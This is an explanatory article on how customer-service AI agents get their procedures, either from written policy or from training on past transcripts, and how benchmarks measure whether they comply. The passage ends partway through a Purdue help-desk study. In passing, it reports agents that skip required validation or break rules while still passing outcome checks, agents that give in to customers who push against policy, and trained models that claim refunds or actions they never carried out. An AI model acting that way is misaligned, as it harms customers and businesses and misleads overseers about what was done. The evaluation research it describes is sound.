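# Customer-service AI agents: following written company policy versus learning procedures from past conversations

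## What are the two ways of giving an agent its procedures?

A customer-service AI agent is a language model that converses with a company's customers and acts on the company's systems, such as by looking up an order or issuing a refund. The company's policy document states what the agent must, may and must not do, and each of its procedures (often called standard operating procedures, or SOPs) sets out the steps and conditions for one kind of request. There are two ways to get these rules into the agent. The company can give the model the written text while it serves the customer, which is known as grounding. Or it can train the model, on past conversations or on material made from the policy, until the model carries out the steps without the text. Mistakes can be expensive. A tribunal has held a company liable for what its chatbot told a customer (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn,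 2026, *Following the Flow the Law Requires*).

Companies automated customer service long before language models. Phone menus, the starting point for *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), led callers through a fixed tree of prompts and keypad choices. Early chatbots similarly sorted each message into one of a fixed set of requests, then used a hand-written flow to determine the next step. Reviewers could read every path in advance, but the flow broke when a customer wrote something its designers had not foreseen. Researchers then trained dialogue systems on recorded conversations. The *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Derek Chen and colleagues, 2021), for example, contains more than 10,000 dialogues between people, covering 55 kinds of request, each with its own sequence of actions under company policy. Language-model agents, which came next, can handle open conversation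 and accept a procedure written in ordinary prose, so a company no longer has to design a flow before it can start.

### What happens in one conversation

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces a continuation. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine which continuation it produces from a given context. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A company can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples it chooses. Retrieval does not change the weights. Instead, software searches a document collection during the conversation and adds what it finds to the context.

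The basic cycle is easiest to see in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for retail and airline agents. The model's context begins with the policy document and a list of tools. A customer then writes a request. At each turn, the model produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to a company system, such as "return this item from this order to this credit card". Software executes the call and adds the result to the context before the model's next turn. This continues until the customer is finished or the agent transfers the case to staff. The agent can see the company's database only through tool results, and the customer sees neither the calls nor the results.

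*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents written policies taken from the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* and treats the tool call as the decision. An agent that tells a customer the refund is approved but never calls the tool has therefore not approved it. The cases also list look-ups that the agent has to make before it decides.

The tools enforce only some of the rules. In Yao and colleagues' environment, using a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error. But the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin class. The agent can reliably enter the right number only if the model has the baggage rule available and applies it.

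Agents in live service have more in their context than a policy and a tool list. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes what the agent's context contains at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. General instructions cover role, tone and legal limits. "Routines" are the procedures the company had already issued to its human staff, rewritten as ordered steps for the agent. The context also includes reply templates, tool descriptions, and a scratchpad that tracks what the agent has learned so far and which step it has reached. Engineers keep a separate version history for each part, so they can revise one routine without changing the rest.

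### A refund procedure on paper

An imaginary online clothing shop has four membership levels. Its return windows are simplified from those that *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) recovered from the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*. The written procedure might read as follows.

1. Identify the customer. Ask for the full name and account ID, and open the account.
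2. Validate the purchase. Ask for the username, email address and order ID, and check them against the order record.
3. Look up the membership level.
4. Apply the refund window, counted from the date of purchase: 30 days for guests, 90 days for bronze members, six months for silver members, no limit for gold members. Exception: if the window has closed, refund anyway when the customer still has both the original receipt and the original packaging.
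5. Issue the refund, or refuse it and explain why.
6. Record the reason for the return.

The order matters because an agent that issues the refund before validating the purchase may pay someone who never bought anything, and one that has not looked up the membership level cannot apply the correct refund window. Recording the reason changes nothing for the customer, and an agent could skip it without anyone in the conversation noticing. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether evaluators grade the outcome or the steps.

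### The same procedure in three transcripts

Suppose instead that the shop never gave its agent this document and has only transcripts of chats between customers and staff. Here are three of them. The last column shows what the staff member knew and did outside the chat.

| Customer | What the customer wrote | What the staff member wrote | What the chat leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wants to return a jacket bought four months ago. Gives her details on request. | Asks for name, account ID, username, email and order ID. Asks her to wait a moment. Confirms the refund. | Ana is a silver member, so the window is six months. The staff member forgot to record a reason. |
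| Ben | Wants to return boots bought 45 days ago. Has the receipt but threw away the box. | Asks for the same details, then about the receipt and the box. Apologises and declines. | Ben is a guest, so the window closed after 30 days. The exception requires both items. |
| Carla | Wants to return a dress bought 100 days ago. Gives all her details in the first message and mentions that she kept the receipt and the box. | Confirms the refund and asks why she is returning the dress. | Carla is a bronze member, so the window closed after 90 days. The exception applies. |

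Without the last column, the shop's decisions look erratic. It refunds a purchase after four months, refuses one after 45 days and refunds another after 100. Ana got her refund because silver members have six months. Ben and Carla were both past the window for their level, and only Carla met the exception. Nobody in the chats mentions a membership level or states the exception. Someone with only the messages could reasonably conclude that the shop takes back jackets and dresses but not boots. They could also conclude that every refund requires a receipt and a box, unless they noticed that nobody asked Ana for either. Carla's chat doesn't include the question about packaging because she answered it before being asked. None of the three customers is a gold member, so the chats contain no evidence of the rule for gold members.

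Real transcripts have the same problem. According to Choubey and colleagues, customers in the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* volunteer information before anyone asks for it, and staff reorder, skip or merge steps. A set of conversations also tends to cover only some of the rules. They give an example of two fragments about a disputed purchase. In one, the staff member finds that the company made an error and processes a refund. In the other, the company made no error, and the staff member asks for the customer's membership level. A reader has to compare the two fragments to infer the rule that membership level matters only when the company is not at fault.

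More detailed records help, but they still leave out the staff member's reasoning. The *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* labels the actions staff took as well as their messages, so it would include a membership look-up but not how the staff member got from "silver" and "four months" to "refund".

Written guidelines also have gaps, but a reader can find and fill them. When Deng and colleagues turned the dataset's guidelines into test cases, they found that the text left some rules implicit, such as when a refund arrives or whether a refused customer may ask for a manager, and they had to write these out themselves.

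### Five designs

Companies and researchers have built at least five designs from these two ideas. The designs differ in where they store the refund window, and a small policy change shows the difference. Suppose the shop cuts the guest window from 30 days to 14.

The simplest design, used by Yao and colleagues, puts the whole policy in the prompt, the part of the context that the company writes in advance. The rule is a sentence in a text file that managers, lawyers and auditors can all read. To change it, the company replaces "30" with "14", and the next conversation starts from the new text. The drawback is length, because the model has to process the whole policy even to answer a question about boots. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) gives the size of the policies in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, as 1,158 words for retail, 1,313 for an airline and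 3,715 for telecommunications, with 13 to 15 tools each. Those are small, simplified companies. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy prompts in real applications can already reach about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A company with too much text for one prompt can keep its policy in a searchable collection and have the agent retrieve the relevant part. The technique goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Its system converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, ranks the passages by their inner product with the question, and gives the model the question along with the best passages. Simpler systems match words, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) does for a banking agent that starts with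 no business rules. That agent works in an environment from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), where 698 documents hold the bank's rules and the only mention of many tools, so an agent that fails to find the right document may not learn that the action it needs exists.

With retrieval, the rule is still readable text, and a log can show which passages the agent had retrieved when it refused Ben. One reason Lewis and colleagues gave for the design is that people can inspect and revise the stored knowledge directly. The shop again edits a sentence, but it also has to find every other article that repeats the 30 days. If it misses one, the agent may retrieve the old number.

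Another option is to turn the policy into steps enforced by ordinary software, which chooses the next step while the agent talks to the customer. Balaji and colleagues represent a procedure as a graph in which each node is one task, with its own short prompt, tools and conditions that determine the next node. After every tool call, a controlling program checks the result against those conditions, moves to the next node, and swaps in that node's prompt and tools. In the clothing shop, the agent would not have the refund tool until the purchase had passed validation.

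A system can also enforce only part of a procedure. Gupta and colleagues generally let the model choose the order of steps, but add mandatory compliance checks. They combine look-ups that always belong together into one tool, so the model cannot call them in the wrong order. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues go further by limiting their debt-collection agent to sentences from a client-approved catalogue.

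Under this design, the refund window becomes a condition in a graph or a line of code. Engineers can inspect it, and so can managers if the company keeps it in a form they can read. To change the number, someone edits the condition and retests. Adding a step takes more work because it needs a node, tools and connections to the rest of the graph. Some rules don't fit the format. In a representative specification from Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, software can check only 8 of the 35 constraints, and the other 27 remain prose that the model has to follow without that check.

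The remaining two designs put the rule in the model's weights. In the first, called internalization, the company trains the model on material derived from the policy text. Liu and colleagues write M(q, I, P) for the model's behaviour given a customer's query q, general instructions I and the full policy P. Training should make M(q, I, id) match M(q, I, P), where id is a short label such as a policy number. The label identifies which of several policies the model should recall, and another system has to supply the right label. The training material includes synthetic examples of requests handled correctly from start to finish, paraphrases of the policy, questions and answers about it, and simulated scenarios for the more complicated conditions. For the clothing shop, one question might be whether a bronze member with a receipt but no box can return a dress after 100 days.

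The original document still exists, but the agent now relies on what is spread across its weights, where nobody can look up the number 30. Staff can only check what the model learned by questioning it or running test cases. To change the window, the company has to produce new training material, train the model again and check that nothing else has shifted. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues object to internalization because it makes every procedure change a model update. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) makes the same point about knowledge in general, arguing that compressing it into a model's parameters gives up "direct writability". The company might instead put the correction in the prompt to override what the model has learned, and Liu and colleagues include such overrides in their tests.

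Finally, a company can fine-tune the model on its transcripts, so that the model learns to produce the message or tool call that staff produced at the same point. This appeals to a company whose procedures exist mainly as habit, because no one has to write a policy. But the model generalises its own rule from cases like Ana's, Ben's and Carla's. That rule is stored in the weights, and there may be no document to compare it with. The cut to 14 days is hardest to make with this method, because every existing transcript shows staff applying the old window. The shop would have to wait for new conversations, correct the old ones or write worked cases by hand. Alternatively, like Choubey and colleagues, it could have a language model extract a written workflow from the transcripts and give that text to the agent. Staff can then read and edit the workflow like any other policy.

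Training can teach a model how to follow procedures without storing any particular procedure in the model. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,506 conversations from 297 different procedures, varying the tool names and the structure of the flow between examples. The agent still receives the current procedure as text in every call, and the company can edit the file that contains it.

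## How is it measured whether an agent followed the procedure?

Suppose Ana, the silver member who bought a jacket four months ago, asks the clothing shop's agent for a refund. One agent follows the whole procedure. Another skips step 2 and never checks her username, email address and order ID against the order record. Both refund Ana the same amount and record the same reason. The shop's database ends up identical because validation only reads records. Skipping the check does no harm here because Ana is who she claims to be, but if a stranger had got hold of her name and account ID, the shop would have lost the price of a jacket.

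An evaluator who grades outcomes passes both agents, while one who grades adherence passes only the agent that validated the purchase. If an agent forgot to record the reason for the return, a less serious lapse, an outcome check would catch it because a field in the database would be empty.

### Comparing the final database

Yao and colleagues grade τ-bench by outcome. For each task, annotators list the database changes a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, software compares the actual database with the one those changes would produce, and any difference counts as a failure. The software also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. In one retail task, the customer wants to know how much she would save in each of two ways, so the strings "54.04" and "41.64" must both appear.

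The method works only if each task has a single correct final state. If a customer didn't mind which card received the refund, there would be two, so Yao and colleagues write the customer's preferences into the task. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved for ambiguities. The resulting grading is fast, cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, they acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

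In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench and had a language model read each full conversation alongside the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the conversations recorded as successes contained a violation. That range overstates how often agents skipped steps, because it also counts conversations in which the agent ignored a customer's stated preference or left a question unanswered.

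Cao and colleagues grade what the agent did separately from what it said about the policy. For example, an agent could correctly refuse Ben's return but falsely tell him that the shop never takes back boots, and the database would still be correct. They also check whether the agent took the actions it claimed to have taken, and whether the prices and dates it quoted came from the company's records.

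### Repeating the attempt

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may validate one purchase and skip the check on the next. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts. Programming benchmarks more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer, who can test several solutions and keep the best one, but not a customer, who has only one conversation with the agent.

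To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. The estimate for the task is the ratio

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k),

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Take an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts out of eight and 15 ways to choose four out of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, about 0.21. Its pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures any four attempts include a success.

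A second agent that always succeeds on three tasks out of four and always fails the other also has a pass^1 of 0.75, but its pass^4 is 0.75 as well. The shop could already use this agent by sending the kind of request it fails to staff, which wouldn't work with an agent that might fail on any request.

Not all benchmarks compute pass^k the same way. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that speak with customers by voice, raises each task's observed success rate to the power k. For 6 successes in 8 attempts, that gives 0.75^4, or about 0.32 instead of 0.21. With few attempts per task, this formula overestimates the true probability on average, so scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

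Repeating a task also doesn't improve how each attempt is graded. An agent that skips validation in all eight attempts can still get a perfect pass^8 if the evaluator checks only the database. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, pass^4 ranged from 18% to 58% across models and domains under τ-bench's own grading, but fell to between 2% and 24% when violations counted as failures.

### Comparing the tool calls

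An evaluator can detect the missing validation by comparing the agent's tool calls with the sequence the procedure requires. Balaji and colleagues do this with their User Journey Coverage Score. A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise its score is the number of correct parameters (the values the agent enters into its calls) divided by the number expected:

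score = (correct parameters) / (expected parameters) if the sequences match, and 0 if they do not.

The User Journey Coverage Score is the average over all conversations. Suppose a refund at the clothing shop requires five calls with ten parameters in total: open the account (name, account ID), validate the purchase (username, email address, order ID), look up the membership level (account ID), issue the refund (order ID, amount) and record the reason (order ID, reason).

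| Conversation | What the agent did | Correct parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made all five calls in order, with every value right | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Made all five calls in order, but refunded the wrong amount | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Never validated the purchase; every other call was right | Not counted | 0 |

The average is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. A final-state check would reverse the ranking of the last two conversations. It would fail the one with the wrong amount, because that error changes the database, and pass the one with the missing validation, which leaves the database unchanged. It isn't obvious that a shop would choose either ranking. Under the scoring used here, an agent that refunds ten times the right amount loses only a tenth of a point, while one that harmlessly repeats the membership look-up loses the whole point.

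Such a strict comparison is fair only if one sequence is correct. Balaji and colleagues ensure this by fixing the tool results in advance, so that each test conversation has one correct path through the procedure. They also create versions in which the customer lacks a required detail or a tool fails. In these versions, the expected sequence omits every call the agent can no longer properly make, and an agent that makes one anyway scores zero. In their loan example, an agent that skips the risk assessment and approves the loan also scores zero, even though the customer gets what they wanted.

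Tool calls are still only part of a procedure. Only the messages show whether the agent asked Ben about both the receipt and the box, or explained why it was refusing him.

### Checking conduct against written rules

In regulated industries, the law can require an agent to tell customers certain things. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires customers to confirm an oral dispute in writing must tell them so and give them the address to send the confirmation to. An agent can file the dispute correctly without telling the customer either of these things.

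*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 tasks built around requirements of this kind, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It turns the regulations into 53 "rule cards", each listing the rule's legal source, when it applies, the behaviour it requires and the evidence a grader should look for. The Regulation E card requires the agent to give the notice before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute.

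During a task, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model, looks up records and prepares a draft. The test software submits the draft once the customer has confirmed it. Each conversation then receives two grades. The outcome grade depends on the final business record. For the process grade, a program checks the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language-model judge compares the conversation with a checklist covering things such as misleading promises. A conversation fails the process grade if it fails even one minor item.

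Seven models attempted each task once, which gave 840 conversations. The outcome was correct in 582 of them (69%), but only 116 (14%) passed both the outcome and procedure grades. The agent broke at least one rule in four-fifths of the conversations with a correct outcome. The gap was widest in banking, where 94% had the right outcome and 6% passed both grades. The choice of grade also changed which models looked best. Deepseek-v4-flash tied for the highest outcome rate, at 77.5%, and passed both grades on 13.3% of tasks. Gpt-5.4 had a lower outcome rate, 64.2%, but passed both grades on 20.8% of tasks.

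How alarming these false successes are depends on which rules the agent broke. In one insurance conversation, the agent submitted the correct review of a total loss without ever checking whether the caller had authority to report it, which most insurers would want to know. The judge also objected to a lesser fault, that the agent had not properly carried over some required notices after correcting its draft. Either fault alone would have failed the conversation. In 47 of the 466 false successes, the agent broke a rule that it must read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority. That rule comes from insurers' own workflows, not from any law. The agents had policy instructions but not the judge's checklist.

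The size of the gap between outcome and process depends partly on which rules the rulebook includes. When Yu and colleagues let gpt-5.4 submit drafts itself, the share of tasks that passed both grades fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of that fall came from rules about submission; without them, the share was 18.3%. The seven agents did not include gpt-6-astra, which was used only as a second judge, but every model tested showed some gap.

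### Comparing the agent with staff

A company with transcripts can use a simpler test that needs no simulated customer or written rules. The company gives the agent a recorded conversation up to some point, has it produce the next message or tool call, and compares the result with what the staff member did. Yao and colleagues point out that one older type of dialogue benchmark tests systems only on conversations collected in advance.

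Comparing an agent's replies with the original transcript rewards imitation. In Ana's original chat, the staff member forgot to record the reason for the return. An agent that makes the same mistake matches the transcript perfectly, while one that completes step 6 loses marks. If the comparison is between words, it can also miss differences in meaning, because "you can return the boots" and "you can't return the boots" are almost identical. The transcript also has no customer reply to a question that staff never asked, so the test stops working as soon as the agent handles the conversation differently.

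This makes similarity especially misleading for an agent trained on transcripts. A high score means that the agent has learned to behave like the staff. If the staff skipped validation in a fifth of their chats, the agent may have learned to skip it too.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Most of these measures rely on simulated customers, which make mistakes. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed conversations and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. Balaji and colleagues found simulated customers who made up details or ended the conversation before the agent could finish. Such errors can also help the agent succeed by accident, as Cao and colleagues report.

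Bogavelli and colleagues check every conversation before grading it and rerun those in which the simulated customer strayed. Across four systems, 12.0% of attempts needed a rerun. Without this check, a similar share of a benchmark's grades could reflect the customer's behaviour as much as the agent's. A comparison is also unfair when one agent happens to get more confused customers than another. Yao and colleagues object that real customers are also confused and that agents have to cope with them, but that is a good reason to include confused customers on purpose.

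Language-model judges make errors, and the CXBench result depends heavily on one such judge. In 329 of the 466 conversations with a correct outcome and a failed process, the judge's verdict was the only reason for the failure. Yu and colleagues had an expert grade 120 conversations, and the judge's verdict matched the expert's on 88% of them. The judge was more often too lenient than too strict. The expert failed 10 of the 33 conversations that the judge had passed, and passed 4 of the 87 that it had failed, so the true rate of compliance may be lower than reported. However, all 120 conversations came from one agent, and Yu and colleagues had used them to refine the judge, so its accuracy on other conversations is unknown.

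People also disagree about such questions. Bogavelli and colleagues compared their judges with human linguists using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On four measures, the judges agreed with the linguists at 0.777 to 0.845, while two linguists grading the same material agreed with each other at 0.740 to 0.825.

The most damaging errors have been in the answer keys. Two groups independently audited the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, Amazon, 2025) found problems in 24 tasks, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton-led, 2026) found problems in 25. Twenty tasks appear on both lists.

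Of the 25 faulty tasks that Kirgis and colleagues identified, eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer, eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, and nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy. In one of those nine, the key required the agent to cancel a basic economy booking that met none of the policy's conditions for cancellation, so an agent could pass only by giving in to the customer and breaking the policy.

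When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Princeton's public leaderboards show a similar increase. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which has all 50 tasks, and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out Amazon's 24.

The corrected scores are better, but they do not account for agents that passed without doing everything the policy required, which is the problem Cao and colleagues documented. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and the language models that helped them reviewed only failed conversations, so the audit looked only for unfair failures. The language models could not have done the audit alone, because GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including many that the human reviewers considered sound.

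Later benchmarks vary in quality. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports no major problems and five minor ones in the 114 telecommunications tasks of τ²-bench. Elsewhere in τ²-bench, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent made all five expected tool calls and correctly answered $708, but it was marked as failing because the answer key listed $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. Review before release can catch such errors. People checked all 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) by hand and found 101 that needed correcting.

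### Consistency apart from success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times on each of the 26 airline tasks left after Amazon's audit and on each task in a benchmark of general research tasks. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. This equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts scores 0.25.

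High consistency in this sense does not mean that an agent performs well. On Princeton's leaderboard for the 26 tasks, one agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, while another with 78.5% accuracy has only 0.50. The less accurate agent is more consistent mainly because it fails the same tasks every time. The measure is useful for checking whether better models are also more consistent, and often they were not. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all 15 models and only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

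The researchers also compared the agents' actions from one run to the next. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but perform them in a different order. In a refund procedure, that could mean paying before validating, or it could mean looking up the membership level a step early, which does no harm. Because this method compares runs with each other and not with the policy, five runs that all skip validation would match perfectly.

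Many models also became less accurate when Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, although most coped well with simulated tool failures. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

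### Common, rare and changed procedures

The benchmarks above mostly break down their results by industry or by type of disruption. To compare an agent that reads the policy with one that learned from transcripts, an evaluator needs to break down results by how often each procedure occurred in the transcripts and whether it has changed since.

An overall average can hide this difference. Suppose 90% of the clothing shop's requests involve common procedures, 8% involve rare ones and 2% involve a rule that has just changed. One agent correctly handles 98% of the common requests, half of the rare ones and none of those involving the changed rule. Another correctly handles 92% of each type. Their averages are 92.2% and 92%, so the first looks slightly better, even though it gets the new rule wrong for every customer affected.

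A random sample of conversations will contain few rare cases, so evaluators have to write them and run each one several times. The most informative cases are those where the usual answer is wrong. For example, most bronze members who ask for a refund after 100 days should be refused, but Carla, who has kept both the receipt and the box, should get her money back. The test also needs cases with gold members, whose rule never appeared in the shop's three transcripts.

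When a procedure changes, the evaluator should run the same requests before and after the change, including some that the old and new rules decide differently. If the shop cuts the refund window for guests from 30 days to 14, only a purchase between 15 and 30 days old, with the receipt or the box missing, shows which rule the agent is using. A guest who asks after 10 days gets a refund under either rule, and one who asks after 45 days without a receipt is refused under either. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time and under varied conditions, but their own experiments vary wording, data formats and tool failures without changing the policy. The test must also include bronze and silver members, whose windows stayed the same, in case the update altered their refunds too.

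## What does a model learn about procedures from past conversations?

To train an agent on transcripts, a company has the model predict each staff message or action from the conversation that came before it. Software then adjusts the model's weights to make the staff member's actual words or tool call slightly more probable in that context. After many thousands of these predictions, the model can continue a new conversation much as the staff would have.

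Write x for the conversation so far and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the staff member's reply. Training lowers the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})],

which is small when the model gave every token of the real reply a high probability. The formula has no term for whether the reply was right, and the clothing shop's 30-day window for guests appears nowhere in it. If the trained agent refuses guests after 30 days, that is because staff did so in chats that looked similar.

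Suppose staff validated the purchase in 80% of refund chats and skipped the check in the other 20%, with nothing in the messages to distinguish the two groups. If the model gives validation a probability of q, its average loss on this choice is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.8. The model has learned how often staff took the step. What the agent does with that depends on how it picks its output. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it skips validation in about a fifth of chats. If it always takes the most probable option, it never skips, and follows the procedure better than the staff did. But that only works when the lapses are scattered. If staff usually skip the check when a customer sounds impatient, the agent will learn to skip it for every impatient customer.

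Missing information causes a worse problem. Suppose 70% of the customers who ask for a refund after 45 days without a receipt are bronze, silver or gold members, who are still within their refund window, and 30% are guests, who are not. If the chats leave out the membership level, the model can only learn that 70% of these customers get their money back. An agent that picks the more likely option refunds every guest, against the rule. Ten times as many transcripts would only make the 70% estimate more precise. To fix this, the shop would have to add the membership look-ups and their results to the training data, and give the agent the same look-up tool.

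### What transcripts hide or distort

Two customers can write identical messages and get opposite answers when the fact that decides the answer is not in the chat. A sample guideline in the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, for example, covers customers who believe the company has added an unknown service to their account. The staff member promises to check, then clicks a button called "Ask the Oracle", which stands in for an internal system and returns yes or no. If the company made an error, the staff member removes the service and can offer a $40 refund. If the customer is mistaken, there is no refund.

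The explanation staff give a customer can also differ from the reason for the decision. Under the same guideline, staff tell a mistaken customer that the email they received was a scam, that they must have misheard their spouse, or that they must have misunderstood the news, depending on how the customer heard about the service. In each case, staff actually refuse because the internal check found no error. A model trained only on the messages could learn that a suspicious email is grounds for refusal, and then refuse someone whose account did contain an error.

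Staff also make mistakes. The participants who played the staff in the dataset had passed a 20-question exam that 80% of candidates failed, but they were keen to finish quickly and often considered only what the customer wanted. The researchers had to add a bonus for correctly identifying the kind of request, which pushed participants to look up the relevant guideline.

Other replies were true when a person wrote them but would be false coming from an agent. Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, encountered this problem when they trained a model on resolved tickets from a computing help desk at Purdue University. Many replies reported an action the staff member had taken, such as "I've added you to the standby queue". Others described a temporary situation, such as maintenance on one of the university's computing clusters. An assistant that learned to write such replies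 would say it had granted access when it had no power to do so, and would announce outages it could not observe.

Barezi and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the staff's actions as guidance for the user, including how to request any change that only staff could make. They then searched for typical phrases to find and delete replies that still claimed to have taken an action or reported a temporary situation. Their first set of search rules missed about 3% of these replies, including "Your purchased 2TB quota has been applied". A stricter set removed 632 of 13,324 question-and-answer pairs, including some useful ones. They also had to mask 4,557 personal details, mostly usernames, that an earlier clean-up had missed and the model could have learned to repeat. In their experience, the greatest risk to quality was that the model would faithfully reproduce unsuitable replies,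 not that it would invent things.

If the clothing shop trained its agent on messages without the matching tool calls, the agent could also learn to write "your refund is on its way" without issuing the refund.

*CARE* (2026) describes a method that takes only wording from staff conversations. It starts with conversations from the deployed agent, whose replies generally follow the intended procedures but can sound formulaic, particularly when a customer is frustrated. Staff express sympathy more naturally, but they have different permissions and work at different stages of the process, so the method leaves the agent's actions, tool calls and results unchanged and rewrites only the text of its messages. A labelling model checks whether a staff reply matches the agent's situation and action.

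### Early experiments with recorded conversations

The experiments published with the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* in 2021 were an early attempt to measure how much a model could learn about procedures this way. The dataset has about 180 conversations for each of 55 kinds of request, 10,042 in total, so no procedure was rare. The researchers trained BERT and several related models, which are far smaller than today's and chose replies from a list instead of writing them.

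At each turn in a conversation, the model had to decide whether to send a message, take an action or end the chat. For an action, it also had to supply the right values, such as an account ID. For a message, it had to pick from 100 candidates the one the staff member had written. The researchers scored the model from each turn to the end of the chat, counting the share of those turns it got right before its first mistake. If a chat has four turns and the model gets only the third one wrong, its scores from the four starting points are 2/4, 1/3, 0 and 1, which average 45.8%.

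The best model, RoBERTa-Large, scored 31.9%, against 82.7% for people, but this gap exaggerates how poorly the model had learned the procedures. It chose correctly between speaking, acting and ending the conversation 87.5% of the time. When it had to act, it picked the right action and field 88.5% of the time and the right value 73.3% of the time. But it ranked the staff member's actual message first only 22.0% of the time, and an equally good paraphrase counted as a mistake. The overall human score came from ordinary conversations, where people probably did not have to guess someone else's exact words.

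The researchers also tested whether the company's guidelines would help. The model first guessed the kind of request, and a filter then blocked every action that the guideline for that kind did not allow. The models did not read the guidelines themselves. The filter lowered the score of BERT-base, one of the smaller models, from 31.3% to 30.6%. When the model guessed wrong, the filter could block the correct action and leave only wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the true kind of request, BERT-base scored 32.3% without the filter and 32.7% with it.

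These differences are small, but they show that a correct rule can make an agent worse if the agent applies it to the wrong request. We can't tell from them what a model could do if it read the guidelines as text. Hiding the staff's earlier actions from BERT-base had a larger effect. Its overall score fell to 29.2%, and its accuracy in choosing whether to speak, act or end the conversation fell from 87.6% to 76.8%.

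*Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan, 2023) used the same dataset to train a small model to write its own replies. A separate model graded how well each exchange carried out the required step, from 0 to 1. The small model scored 0.50 when trained on messages alone, 0.60 when past actions were included, and 0.68 when it predicted the next step before writing. When given the correct next step, it scored 0.79.

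They then trained the agent further by rewarding replies that the grading model scored highly. When the agent was given the correct step, its score rose to 0.87, the same as for real staff replies. Its score did not improve when it had to predict the step itself, which it did correctly about 68% of the time. The agent could learn to word a step well but still had trouble knowing which step came next. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, scored 0.84 without fine-tuning when its prompt contained the written guideline, some example conversations and the correct next step.

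The grading model is a weak guide to actual compliance, though. Three people who had the full policy gave the real staff replies an average score of only 0.46, and the correlation between their judgements and the grading model's ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

### Resolved tickets against current documentation

In the more recent Purdue study, Barezi and colleagues compared learning from staff with looking up written text. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 11,244 questions and rewritten answers from resolved tickets. They also built an assistant that searched 849 pages of the help desk's current documentation and passed the six best passages to Llama 3.1, with instructions to answer only from those passages.

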